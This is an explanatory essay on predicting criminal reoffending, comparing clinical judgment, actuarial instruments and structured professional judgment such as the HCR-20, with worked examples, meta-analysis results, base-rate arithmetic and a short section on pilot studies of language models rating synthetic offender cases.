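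Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised the correlation to .35, and an equation fitted to those averages did no better, at .33. Averaging had already cancelled out much of the random variation, so the equation had little left to remove. This is good evidence that the individual psychologists were less accurate because they were inconsistent.

The bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues is a second case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a model trained to predict the judges' decisions, not the defendants' behaviour, did better at reducing crime than the judges. Goldberg's psychologists had the same information as their equations, but the bail judges had more than the model because they saw the defendants and heard the lawyers. The model left out both what the judges learned this way and their irrelevant reactions. Since it did better without them, the judges did harm, on balance,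 when they departed from their usual practice.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues also tested whether judges had useful information that was missing from the record. The same judge often released more people in some courthouses, months or days of the week than in others. If defendants in those settings had seemed safer for reasons missing from the record, they should have committed fewer crimes than their records predicted, but they did not. Some judges may still have noticed important things in particular cases, if their other mistakes cancelled out the benefit.

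### Random weights

An equation fitted to an expert's judgments might do well because it preserves the expert's sense of how much each fact matters. If so, its weights should work better than arbitrary ones. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a test of this that he carried out with a colleague, Corrigan. For each of five tasks they generated 10,000 equations with random weights, making sure only that each fact counted in the right direction. The table shows the average correlation with the outcome:

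| Task | People | Equations fitted to people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Graduate grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

Random weights did about as well as the equations fitted to people's judgments, and equal weights did better in every task. People evidently knew whether each fact made the outcome more or less likely, but their judgments of how much weight to give it added little accuracy. None of the tasks involved crime, but Burgess's equal weights worked for parolees for the same reason.

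In the ellipse task, experimenters gave each ellipse a value by multiplying pairs of its features, such as size and greyness, so no weighted sum of the features could be exactly right. People were told the correct value after every attempt, but adding the features with equal weights still worked better than their judgments.

Dawes knew of only one published study in which equations fitted to experts' judgments failed to beat the experts. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 72% for equations that imitated them. But some of the financial ratios had a few extreme values, and when Goldberg rescaled those ratios, 72% of the equations beat the loan officers they imitated. Criminal records raise the same problem, since the difference between no convictions and two probably matters more than the difference between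 20 and 22. Capping the points for past convictions keeps an instrument from giving the last two too much weight.

### Recht's argument

Recht offers an explanation that doesn't depend on any human weakness. He assumes that researchers score each forecast and average the scores, and that everyone with the same recorded facts receives the same forecast. Suppose a share *q* of such a group reoffends and the forecast for each member is *p*. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the group's average is

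*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the best forecast for each person is the group's reoffending rate.

Imagine 100 prisoners with violent records, of whom 40 will reoffend, and 100 without, of whom ten will.

| Forecaster | Violent record | No violent record | Average Brier score |
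|---|---|---|---|
| Uses each group's rate | 40% | 10% | 0.165 |
| Exaggerates the difference | 60% | 5% | 0.186 |
| Gives everyone the base rate | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |

The forecaster who exaggerates ranks the groups correctly, so she would have the same AUC as the one who uses the rates, but her Brier score is little better than that of someone who ignores the records. Inconsistency also worsens the score. If she gave half the men with violent records 20% and the other half 60%, for no good reason, her forecasts for the group would still average 40%, but her Brier score for that group would be 0.28, compared with 0.24 for someone who said 40% every time.

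Recht shows that the same reasoning applies to other scores averaged over individuals. Once researchers have chosen the score, the best forecast depends only on the outcome rate among people with the same recorded facts. He calls this "metrical determinism" and concludes that statistical rules are more accurate than clinical intuition "almost by definition".

### What the scoring does not explain

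The algebra correctly identifies the best forecast, but it doesn't show whether a psychologist or a rule is more likely to make it. A psychologist who also said 40% and 10% would tie with the rule. The rule relies only on the rates of earlier prisoners, which may be wrong for the next group. Clinicians matched or beat the rule in about half of the studies Grove and Meehl reviewed, so the scoring alone does not settle which forecasts better.

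Averaging also doesn't prevent an expert from benefiting from extra information. Suppose the psychologist interviews the 100 men with violent records and correctly divides them into 50 with a 60% chance of reoffending and 50 with a 20% chance. Her average Brier score would be 0.20, which beats the rule's 0.24. Recht follows Meehl in giving the expert and the rule the same data, so his argument excludes this possibility. In most real comparisons the expert had more information, and the argument can't explain why the extra information helped so little.

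A fixed rule does well partly because much of the extra information is less useful than it looks. Dawes introduced a cutoff for applicants to Oregon's graduate programme in psychology, then secretly passed his colleagues some applicants who fell below it but had special strengths. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. Dawes and colleagues explain that for every such applicant there was one above the cutoff with a comparable strength. Hale's job offer may also be less useful than it looks. Some of the 400 earlier prisoners with his score presumably had job offers too, and the 35% forecast already reflects what happened to them. The offer should change his forecast only if men with job offers reoffended less than others with the same score.

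People also make poor use of information that does matter. In the Pennsylvania parole study, interviewers' ratings of "assaultive potential" correlated at .27 with the seriousness of reconvicted parolees' new crimes, while a yes or no on past heroin use correlated at .45. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, found that algorithms outperformed people when the researchers supplied more risk factors.

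Recht's argument also doesn't explain why crude rules succeed. His best forecast depends on past outcome rates, but nobody used outcomes to set the random or equal weights in Dawes's table. Those equations did well because they counted sensible facts in the right direction every time. The psychological explanation therefore accounts for crude rules better than the mathematical one does. The mathematical explanation is more useful for calibration, since an instrument that reports past rates should give more accurate percentages than an expert who has never seen them.

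Recht does not think the actuarial rule should always decide. A doctor or judge may consider benefits that the score doesn't record, and the person affected cares more about their own case than about the average. That is a good reason not to treat sentencing as only a matter of prediction. But a parole board that wants fewer violent offences among the people it releases is concerned with an average, so the scoring is appropriate for that purpose.

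### Where the advantage should hold

Both explanations depend on conditions that some offenders' cases don't meet. The rule is less trustworthy in those cases, but the expert isn't necessarily more trustworthy, because the same problem often affects both.

The rule needs a small number of possible outcomes that someone can later check. "Will Hale be arrested for violence within three years?" meets this condition. Meehl thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions such as "What would keep him off heroin?" Some outcomes are harder to check than they appear. If a man released after assaulting his partner attacks her again and she doesn't call the police, he will count as a success in the records. The choice of outcome also matters a great deal, even with good records. In the bail study's simulations, releasing the same number of people according to their risk of missing court reduced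 arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. An algorithm trained to predict those arrests reduced them by 57.3%.

The important facts also have to be in the data. In Harris County, depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions did not fit any good simple model of how that magistrate usually decided. Manchanda and colleagues checked a sample of these by hand, and every one involved a recording error, charges from outside the county, or details from the hearing that were missing from the data. A rule that used only local records could therefore classify a man with two robbery convictions in a neighbouring county as a first offender. A magistrate with his full history would have an advantage over the rule, at least until the agency added those convictions to the data.

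A rule also needs many past cases with known results, which may not exist for terrorist offenders. Suppose a country has released 200 people convicted of terrorism, and six have committed another terrorist offence. Grove and Meehl note that ten yes-or-no facts can divide people into 1,024 groups, about five times the number released here. If three of the six had fought abroad, that could easily be chance. Dawes suggests having 15 to 20 cases for each item before preferring fitted weights to equal ones. For ten items that means 150 to 200 cases, but even 200 are too few when only six people reoffended. Equal weights wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would still have to know which facts raise the risk. An expert on terrorism has the same six cases to learn from, though she may know something about a prisoner's group and whether it still exists.

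A large sample doesn't help if the people in it are too different from the person being assessed. On the instrument used for Hale, a 50-year-old nurse who poisoned several patients and has no earlier convictions would score one point out of nine, for a violent current offence. Most past prisoners with one point probably committed an ordinary assault, so their reoffending rate isn't good evidence of her risk. That depends more on whether she will ever again have access to patients, which the instrument doesn't include.

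A fixed rule also needs new cases to resemble the ones it was built from. If Hale's state stopped treating drug possession as a crime, a forecast of his chance of any new arrest would immediately be too high. A change in who is released can cause a less obvious error. In Harris County, release on minor charges depended on ability to pay until a court settlement in 2019, so a rule built from defendants released before then would mostly reflect people who could afford bail. Its rates might be wrong for the poorer defendants released since.

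An expert can take a new law into account on the day it comes into force, whereas an agency may need years of outcomes to recalculate its rates. To keep a rule current, Dawes and colleagues recommend recording whether each case came before or after a change and testing whether the items still predict in the same way. A small agency could also use other agencies' data. In a study of 82 law schools, weights that blended each school's results with those of the rest generally predicted new students' grades better than either the school's own weights from the year before or the average weights for all schools. Many organisations neglect updating their rules, and Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades although they become ineffective within years.

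Finally, people must not be able to change their scores without changing their risk. Hale can't undo a conviction he received at 16. Similarly, Oregon could safely publish its admissions formula because applicants couldn't change grades they had already received. Answers about attitudes or current drug use are easier to manipulate, and once every prisoner learns which answers lower the score, those answers are no more informative than faked remorse.

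Lawyers can also change a score. Suppose Hale's lawyer had persuaded the prosecutor to accept a guilty plea to theft instead of robbery. Hale would lose the point for a violent current offence and score 6 instead of 7, although he had done the same thing. The instrument would give him the rate for men with 6 points, which would probably be too low. A psychologist who read the police account would still see that he had robbed someone.

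## Structured professional judgment as a compromise

Structured professional judgment (SPJ) lets an assessor take into account what a score misses, such as a robbery recorded as a theft after a plea bargain. But she must also consider every factor on a list, so she could not ignore Martin Hale's heroin use or work record, however much his remorse had impressed her.

*The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* (Challinor, Ogundalu and colleagues, 2021) dates the first version of the HCR-20, the best-known guide for structured professional judgment, to 1993. The letters stand for the historical, clinical and risk management factors it covers. Psychologists soon wrote similar guides for violence against partners and for sexual violence, and by 2008 there were 16 in all, two of them for children.

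The founders accepted that unaided judgment had a poor record. Guy (2008), in *Performance Indicators of the Structured Professional Judgment Approach for Assessing Risk*, explains that they also saw faults in actuarial instruments and wanted to avoid the weaknesses of both approaches. They complained mainly that a score does not show how to manage the risk. A parole board that hears "35%" still doesn't know whether Hale needs a drug clinic or a curfew. A short fixed list can also omit the most important fact about a person, as with the nurse who poisoned her patients. Meanwhile, American courts had begun to hold clinicians liable for negligently failing to protect a patient's potential victims, so a clinician with a dangerous patient needed a plan as well as a forecast. Stephen Hart, one of the method's developers, wrote in 1998 that "the clinical task is violence prevention, not violence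 prediction", a line quoted in *Do Risk Assessment Tools Help Manage and Reduce Risk of Violence* (Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson, 2018).

Developers of these guides choose factors from the research literature as a whole rather than from a single sample. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* suggests that this helps the guides work in new places. This should at least reduce overfitting.

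### Assessing Martin Hale with the HCR-20

Suppose a psychologist assesses Hale with Version 3 of the HCR-20, which appeared in 2013 and has seven steps. She first gathers information from his file, an interview, prison staff and his sister, and then rates the 20 factors. Ten cover past problems, five cover the last six months and five cover the next six, according to *Predicting violence in female forensic inpatients with substance use disorders*. The developers' form, *Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20* (Douglas, Hart and colleagues, 2013), has separate boxes for whether each factor is present and how relevant it is. *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women incarcerated* explains that an assessor can omit a factor for lack of reliable information.

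The third step is to rate how relevant each factor is to this person's violence. Plenty of people have never held a job for long, and for most of them it has nothing to do with violence. Her ratings for Hale, with some new details of his invented history, are as follows:

| Factor | What she finds | Present | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Past problems** | | | |
| Violence | Robbed a taxi driver at 28 and a shop at 32 | Yes | High |
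| Other antisocial behaviour | Thefts from the age of 16 | Yes | Moderate |
| Relationships | Two partners left over his drug use | Partly | Low |
| Employment | Has never kept a job for a year | Yes | High |
| Substance use | Heroin since he was 22 | Yes | High |
| Major mental disorder | None | No | Low |
| Personality disorder | None diagnosed | No | Low |
| Traumatic experiences | No reliable information | Omitted | Omitted |
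| Violent attitudes | Says that shops are insured | Partly | Low |
| Response to treatment or supervision | Left drug treatment twice | Yes | High |
| **Last six months** | | | |
| Insight | Blames heroin but thinks he is cured | Partly | High |
| Violent thoughts or intentions | None | No | Low |
| Symptoms of major mental disorder | None | No | Low |
| Instability | One fight in prison | Partly | Moderate |
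| Response to treatment or supervision | Attends a drug course but failed one test | Partly | High |
| **Next six months** | | | |
| Professional services and plans | Nobody has arranged a clinic place | Yes | High |
| Living situation | His sister lives near his old dealer | Partly | High |
| Personal support | Sister and her husband will help | No | Low |
| Response to treatment or supervision | May miss appointments, as before | Partly | High |
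| Stress or coping | No savings and only one job offer | Partly | Moderate |

She can also add factors that are not on the list, and she notes that Hale owes money to another prisoner.

The fourth step, called formulation, is to explain why this person has been violent. *The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk* (Chevalier, 2017) quotes the manual's advice to "tell a story about an individual" that connects the separate facts. The psychologist notices that Hale committed both robberies within weeks of losing a job and going back to heroin. For ten months between them he worked, stayed off the drug and, as far as anyone knows, hurt nobody. She concludes that he robs people for drug money when he has no wages. His work, heroin use and habit of leaving treatment therefore matter a good deal, and his attitudes matter less.

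Next she imagines how he might be violent again, considering how likely each scenario is, how soon it might happen and how badly someone could be hurt. In the most likely scenario, the garage lays him off, and he starts missing appointments, relapses and robs a shop with a knife, as he did last time. In a worse version, the shopkeeper fights back and Hale stabs him. In a third, the prisoner he owes sends someone to collect the money, and a fight breaks out at his sister's flat.

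The sixth step is a plan to prevent these things. The HCR-20 divides such plans into treatment, supervision, monitoring and the protection of potential victims. The psychologist recommends a place at a drug clinic from the day of release and regular meetings with a probation officer. She also recommends weekly drug tests and a monthly call to the garage, because losing the job would be the earliest warning sign. Finally, she advises the board to ban Hale from going near the shop and to tell its owner when he is released.

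Finally, she gives three summary ratings. She rates his risk of future violence as moderate. She also rates his risk of serious physical harm as moderate, because he has carried a knife but never used it. She rates his risk of imminent violence as low, as long as he has the job and the clinic place. She adds that she would rate him high if the board released him without the clinic place. His actuarial forecast would be 35% with or without it.

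Suppose the board accepts the plan and releases him. In the fifth month the garage lays him off. His probation officer finds out that week, the clinic starts seeing him more often, and he gets other work. Three years after his release, police have not arrested him for violence.

### The dispute over the final judgment

Vernon Quinsey and colleagues, who developed the VRAG, want actuarial scores to replace clinical judgment altogether. According to Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, advocates of this view would give the score close to 100% of the weight. Once an assessor is free to depart from the total, her mood and the prisoner's charm can affect the result again. Meehl also insisted that an interpretation of a case needs evidence like any other claim. The story about Hale is plausible, but it rests on two robberies, and another psychologist might explain them by a liking for danger.

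The HCR-20's developers replied that adding up factors ignores how they work in a particular person. Christopher Webster, Kevin Douglas, Hart and a colleague wrote in the Version 2 manual that summing the factors and applying fixed cutoffs made "little sense" for clinical purposes. A man with few of the listed factors may still be very dangerous, for instance if he has no criminal record but has bought a gun and named his intended victim.

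Hart and colleagues also questioned the evidence for actuarial prediction. According to Guy, they objected that most of the comparisons Grove and colleagues reviewed in 2000 concerned a person's present condition, such as a diagnosis. In 2001 Thomas Litwack found only eight studies that directly compared clinical and actuarial judgments of violence risk, and none clearly favoured either method. The 2025 meta-analysis has since answered much of this objection for unaided judgment, but not for summary risk ratings.

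Public bodies in Britain favoured structured professional judgment. Scotland's Risk Management Authority decided in 2007 that assessors could use instruments based on static items, but only as part of a structured professional assessment. English guidance from the same year recommended basing risk management on structured clinical judgment where suitable tools existed.

A psychologist who needs a treatment plan can still use an actuarial forecast, since actuarial instruments such as the LSI-R also cover factors that treatment might change. She could also follow all the HCR-20's steps to plan Hale's treatment and then base the forecast on the sum of his ratings. Her own judgment improves the forecast only if it predicts better than that sum or adds predictive information to it.

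### Judgment against the sum of the same items

In the 2007 review by Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, SPJ had an average *d* of .42 for sexual reoffending, about the same as unaided judgment (.43) and well below the actuarial instruments designed for that outcome (.70). But the average covers only five findings and leaves out one extreme result. Including that result raises it to .57, halfway between the other two methods, so whether SPJ appears to improve on unaided judgment depends on a single study.

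The same review contains a more direct test. In five studies, assessors rated a fixed list of items and then gave a final judgment, and researchers also added up the ratings. The judgment and the total were therefore based on the same information about the same people. Three of the studies used the SVR-20. The others used a later guide, the Risk for Sexual Violence Protocol (RSVP), and a guide for adolescents, the ERASOR.

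| Guide | People | Reoffended sexually | *d* for final judgment | *d* for summed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVR-20 | 51 | 10 | .21 | −.04 |
| SVR-20 | 73 | 24 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| SVR-20 | 121 | 47 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| RSVP | 53 | 15 | .97 | .53 |
| ERASOR | 77 | 13 | .14 | .31 |
| Average | | | .93 | .82 |

The averages correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.74 and 0.72, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In both studies where the sum predicted better, students with little experience of real assessments made the judgments. Their inexperience may explain the result, but two master's theses are weak evidence for that. The studies are also not fully independent, because the 53 men assessed with the RSVP were a subset of the 73 in the second row. In Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's 2009 update of their review, the summed SVR-20 predicted better than its summary rating, with a *d* of .66 against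 .46.

Chevalier settled much of the question with a far larger collection of samples. She used published figures and asked researchers for unpublished ones, because they might report the comparison only when judgment added something to the total score. Across 69 samples with 10,871 people, the average AUC was 0.701 for the summary risk rating and 0.698 for the total score. The two differed significantly in only eight samples, and chance alone would produce three or four such differences.

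Yet the ratings contained information that the totals lacked. When Chevalier put both into the same equation, a higher rating was associated with about twice the odds of reoffending (an odds ratio of 1.96) among people with the same total. Suppose 20% of the people with a certain total and a moderate rating are later violent. If the ratio applies to one step up the scale, about 33% of those with the same total and a high rating would be. Combining two equally accurate forecasts can be more accurate than using either alone if they make different mistakes. The summary rating loses detail because it has only three levels, while the total leaves out whatever the assessor noticed about how the factors fit together.

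This is some of the best evidence in favour of professional judgment, but it doesn't support letting the assessor overrule the total score. It suggests using both, perhaps by including the assessor's rating as one more item in a formula. Meehl's distinction between collecting and combining information allows for this. Researchers would still need to test such a formula on new people.

Other reviews also found little difference between SPJ and actuarial instruments. Guy collected 113 reports and found that neither method was clearly better in the 44 samples where researchers had compared them directly. *What Works! A Meta-Analysis of General Risk Prediction Instruments* (French, 2021) covered 263 studies and more than a million people, and found the two methods about equally accurate for general reoffending. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*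 (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) produced the 41% figure for people classed as high risk, but it combined several tools, so the figure is weak evidence about which method is better.

Many of these researchers had a stake in the answer. Douglas and Hart supervised Guy's thesis, and Hanson helped to develop the Static-99. Reports of the research can also be too enthusiastic. Palo Alto University's *When Assessing Sexual Violence, Guided Clinical Decision Making Can Outperform Algorithms* summarises a study of 100 men over ten years, which Hart co-wrote. Despite the headline, the study found that the RSVP predicted sexual violence only about as well as two actuarial instruments.

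### Testing the list instead of the judgment

Researchers who want a single number for Hale can convert "no", "partly" and "yes" into 0, 1 and 2 and add them up, which gives him 20 points out of 40. The total leaves out the relevance ratings, the explanation of his robberies, the scenarios and the psychologist's conclusion, so it would be the same if she had rated him low or high risk. A study that tests only such totals can show at most that the HCR-20 has a good list of factors.

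Most studies of the HCR-20 have used totals or other scores. Challinor and colleagues found 191 studies of Version 2, of which 176 (92%) used scores and only 40 examined the final judgment. All 95 studies of Version 2's predictive accuracy used scores, and 24 also tested the final judgment. Ten of the 21 studies of Version 3 examined the final ratings, a larger share than for Version 2. One study looked at the quality of the explanations, and none tested the scenarios or the management plans. The review's search ended in 2018, so it misses more recent work on Version 3.

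Totals are convenient because researchers can calculate them from old files, and they separate people more finely than a three-level summary rating does. But relying on totals makes it hard to interpret claims that SPJ is as accurate as an actuarial instrument. *HCR-20 (Version 3)*, a web page from the developers' university, Simon Fraser, states that reviews have found Version 2 as good as other approaches or better, but many of those results compare one total with another. Guy's review reported an average AUC of 0.71 for SPJ and 0.68 for actuarial instruments, but Chevalier points out that Guy had first averaged the summary rating and the total within each sample.

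*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of patients discharged from secure hospitals. For violent reoffending, Version 2 of the HCR-20 had an average AUC of 0.69, the same as the VRAG. Given what Challinor and colleagues found, the HCR-20 figure probably reflects the accuracy of its total score more than that of assessors' judgments. There were too few suitable studies of Version 3 to pool. The review rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias, and only one study had reported calibration.

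They also found that the ten historical items alone had an AUC of 0.72. The estimates overlap, so the historical items may be no better than the full list, but there was no sign that the other ten items improved the forecast. Those other items require the most judgment, and five of them concern only the six months after the assessment, whereas some of the studies followed patients for years. They may still be useful for planning. The prison service in the Australian state of Victoria first screens women by scoring the historical items from their files, and gives a full assessment only to those who score at least 8 out of 20.

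### Language models as assessors

Language models can also act as assessors. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, Farber (2025) wrote ten synthetic cases and gave them to three experienced criminologists and to the versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini available in September 2024. Each assessor rated every case from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk). The models' ratings averaged 3.4 and the criminologists' averaged 2.8. The models also agreed with one another more closely (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the criminologists did (0.56).

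The models referred to past violence, drug use and mental disorder about twice as often as the criminologists did, and recommended more intensive treatment. The criminologists paid more attention to recent improvement and more often suggested a gradual return to the community. In one case, a criminologist gave a man credit for six months of better self-control, while Claude treated his history of violence as a sign that he would be violent again.

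None of this shows which ratings were right, because people in synthetic cases cannot reoffend. If all three models rate Hale at 4 because he has robbed two people, they agree perfectly, but they are all wrong if most men like him do not reoffend. Models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes. Disagreement still matters, because three criminologists who give the same man different ratings can't all be right.

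The study is also a weak test of the HCR-20. Farber published a correction in December 2025 explaining that the models had worked from general instructions, without the manual. Some of the reported figures are impossible. The criminologists made 30 ratings and supposedly gave the lowest rating 15% of the time, which would be four and a half ratings. The models are now more than two years old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

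A second pilot study, *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), compared the recommendations of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with judges' decisions in 150 cases. This comparison also measures agreement rather than accuracy, since a model that matched the judges every time would repeat every error they made. To measure accuracy, researchers would need the files of real people released years ago, with known outcomes that the models had no access to.

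### Whether the plans prevent violence

Hale's three years without an arrest do not show that his plan worked, because 65 of every 100 earlier prisoners with his score also avoided arrest for violence. To find out whether such plans help, researchers have to compare people whose assessors used the method with similar people whose assessors did not. They have rarely done this, although prevention is the method's stated purpose.

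Only one of the 206 studies that Challinor and colleagues examined tested whether using the HCR-20 reduced violence. Henrik Belfrage, who co-wrote Version 3, and two colleagues studied a maximum-security prison wing with 47 residents in 2004. Staff learned to use the guide, assessed the residents and agreed on plans for managing them. Violent incidents fell from an average of 14 a year to 5. A fall that large was unlikely to be due to chance, but the study had no comparison wing. The earlier period may have been unusually violent, or the training may have made staff more watchful.

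Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson reviewed 73 studies of what happened after professionals used risk assessment tools of any kind. The findings on violence and reoffending were mixed, and the reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that the tools reduced either. One reason may be that staff often did not act on the results. They matched the intensity of their efforts to a person's risk only moderately well, and left many of the problems they had identified untreated. Hale benefits from an assessor's recommendation of a clinic place only if the clinic has one and somebody books it. The tools seemed to help more where agencies introduced them carefully and trained staff in managing risk.

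Supporters of actuarial methods have been equally cautious. Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Zoe Hilton wrote in 2010 that nobody could promise that any formal assessment, actuarial or not, would improve real decisions about risk. Some of the better evidence since the HCR-20 appeared comes from two randomised trials on psychiatric wards, published in 2008 and 2011. Both used the Brøset Violence Checklist, a six-item actuarial tool for forecasting short-term violence. A later review found that the trials gave some support to the idea that risk assessment reduces aggression.

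## What a score says about one person

When a parole board reads that a prisoner is "high risk", it needs to know what share of people with that label reoffend. This share, the **positive predictive value**, depends on both the instrument and the base rate of reoffending.

### One instrument, two prisons

Suppose an instrument labels 70% of future reoffenders high risk (its sensitivity) and 70% of everyone else low risk (its specificity). Two prisons each use it on 1,000 people due for release. Of these people, 100 from the first prison and 400 from the second will reoffend.

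| | 10% base rate | 40% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 70 | 280 |
| Others labelled high risk (false alarms) | 270 | 180 |
| **Share of the high-risk group who reoffend** | **21%** | **61%** |
| Reoffenders labelled low risk | 30 | 120 |
| Others labelled low risk | 630 | 420 |
| **Share of the low-risk group who reoffend** | **4.5%** | **22%** |

In the first prison, false alarms far outnumber correct warnings because nine times as many people will not reoffend as will. Someone labelled low-risk in the second prison is slightly more likely to reoffend than someone labelled high-risk in the first. A judge who read the labels the same way in both prisons would make serious mistakes.

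In the first prison, more than 95% of the prisoners labeled low-risk do not reoffend, but neither do 90% of all the prisoners there.

### Predictive values in real studies

The 41% figure from Fazel and colleagues is the median positive predictive value of tools for predicting violence, meaning the share of people rated moderate or high risk who were violent. Of the people rated low risk, 91% were not violent. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* applies the 41% to people at high risk, but the share for that group alone was probably greater.

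The tools gave a moderate or high rating to 92% of the people who became violent and 64% of those who did not. The median base rate of violence in these samples was 32%. At that rate, a person's chance of becoming violent would be about 41% with a moderate or high rating and about 9% with a low one. The low rating was much more informative, but only about a quarter of people would receive it. A hospital would have to detain about two people with a moderate or high rating to prevent violence by one of them, and could discharge about ten with a low rating for each one who went on to be violent.

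In the middle half of the samples, the positive predictive value ranged from 27% to 60%. For tools that predict sexual offending, it averaged 23%.

In *The key role of base rates*, Weber, Schnyder and colleagues (2025) show for four instruments that some of this variation comes from base rates. They pooled studies to estimate each instrument's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, then calculated predictive values for the lowest and highest recent base rates they could find. The Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA) predicts violence against a partner.

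| Instrument | Base rate | High-risk group who reoffend | Low-risk group who do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-99R | 2% | 6% | 99% |
| | 13% | 33% | 92% |
| VRAG | 13% | 23% | 92% |
| | 21% | 35% | 87% |
| ODARA | 13% | 24% | 93% |
| | 46% | 64% | 79% |
| LSI-R | 27% | 36% | 81% |
| | 53% | 63% | 58% |

The four instruments had almost the same median AUC, between 0.68 and 0.71, but the positive predictive values ranged from 6% to 64%. In the group used to develop the VRAG, 31% were violent again, and at that base rate its positive predictive value would be 48%. In Austria, where the base rate is 13%, it would be less than 24%.

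These estimates are rough because only 24 of the 102 studies gave enough information to be included in the calculation, and those 24 used different cutoffs. The Static-99R's false-alarm rate, estimated at 14%, could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 42%.

Weber and colleagues recommend that assessors rely mainly on a person's rank, because base rates change over time and between countries. An assessor following this advice would tell the board that about 85% of men convicted of sexual offences score lower than Colin Marsh, the fictional man with a Static-99R score of 5. His rank may well be more stable than his percentage forecast, but the board can't tell from his rank whether his chance of reoffending is 5% or 50%. Judges and mock jurors tend to overestimate risk even when they see the actual rates, and a rank alone might lead them to overestimate it even more.

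### Good ranking with bad percentages

The instrument has an AUC of 0.70 in both prisons, counting ties as half, because the AUC depends only on ranking. A study that reports only the AUC therefore can't show that the forecasts are twice as high as they should be.

An agency that knows its own base rate can use it to correct a forecast. Martin Hale's forecast is 35%, which is odds of 0.54 to 1. Suppose 25% of all the prisoners that table is based on committed a violent offence, but only 12% do in the state where Hale lives. The odds for prisoners in general are then 0.14 in his state, compared with 0.33 in the table, so Hale's odds should fall in the same proportion, to 0.22, which gives a corrected forecast of 18%. This assumes the score separates violent from non-violent people equally well in both places, which the agency would have to check with its own records.

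*Prediction of reoffending risk in men convicted of sexual offences* (Yu, Molero and colleagues, 2022) did report calibration for OxRIS, a set of free online calculators. The study, by the tool's developers, used Swedish national registers to follow 16,231 men. For violent reoffending, which includes sexual offences, the AUC was about 0.76. The average forecast was between 3% and 17% higher than the observed rate, depending on the period. If 10% of the men were reconvicted, for instance, the average forecast would be between 10.3% and 11.7%.

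Yu and colleagues got similar results for 3,557 men whose data they had not used to build the calculators. But these men came from the same country and the same years, so the percentages may be wrong elsewhere or today. Only about 3% of the men in the study were reconvicted of a sexual offence within five years, while the Static-99R's forecast for Marsh is 12.8%. His above-average score may explain some of the difference, as may the forecast's inclusion of charges as well as convictions, but a Swedish court should still want local evidence before relying on it.

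### Can a group's rate apply to one man?

Even a perfectly calibrated 12.8% is a rate among men with Marsh's score, while the board has to decide about Marsh. The psychologist Gordon Allport objected to this step in 1942, in a passage that Recht quotes. Allport's example was a delinquent from a broken home, but the argument applies equally to Marsh:

1. Of men with Marsh's score, 12.8% face a new charge or conviction for a sexual offence within five years.
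2. Marsh himself either will or will not.
3. The outcome depends on causes in his own life, and apart from accidents, anyone who knew them all could predict it perfectly.
4. His chance is therefore either 0% or 100%, and never 12.8%.

The second step is plainly true, and the third may be. But the conclusion follows only if "chance" means the forecast of someone who knows everything about Marsh, and nobody on the board does. The same reasoning would imply that a face-down card can't have a one-in-four chance of being a diamond, because it already is one or isn't. Someone who has to bet before seeing the card should still use one in four.

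The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered a similar objection from doctors in 1952. If every patient is unique, he argued, then clinical experience is no guide either, since it consists of observations of other patients. A psychologist who thinks Marsh is dangerous because he reminds her of three men she once assessed is also reasoning from a group, but a very small one. Meehl agreed that cases are unique, but added that if a clinician feels surer than usual about a case, the only reason to trust the feeling is that she has usually been right when she felt that way, and this too is a rate based on past cases.

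These replies show that experts can't avoid the problem by rejecting statistics, but they don't establish which group to use. Marsh belongs to many groups, and his forecast would rise from 12.8% to 21.2% if the assessor placed him among men with unusually high risks and needs.

### A margin of error for one person

Stephen Hart, one of the HCR-20's developers, gave the objection a mathematical form in 2007 with two colleagues, Michie and Cooke. They started from the fact that any rate estimated from a sample has a margin of error, which grows as the sample shrinks. A standard formula gives the 95% margin for a rate *p* observed among *n* people, with *z* equal to 1.96:

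(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

In the fifth of the VRAG's nine categories, 41 of 116 people, or 35%, committed another violent offence. The formula gives a margin of 27% to 44% for the group. Hart and colleagues reasoned that a forecast for one person should use *n* = 1, which widens the margin to between 3% and 91%. They concluded that the margins for individuals made the results "virtually meaningless". If they were right, Hale's 35% would be virtually meaningless too.

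*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) identifies several errors in this calculation. In the formula, *n* is the number of people whom researchers observed. Setting it to 1 while keeping the rate at 35% describes an impossible study, because the rate for one observed person can only be 0% or 100%. The formula is also unreliable for very small samples. The result is still a margin for the group's rate, not for one person's risk, and it is far too wide because the calculation ignores nearly all the data.

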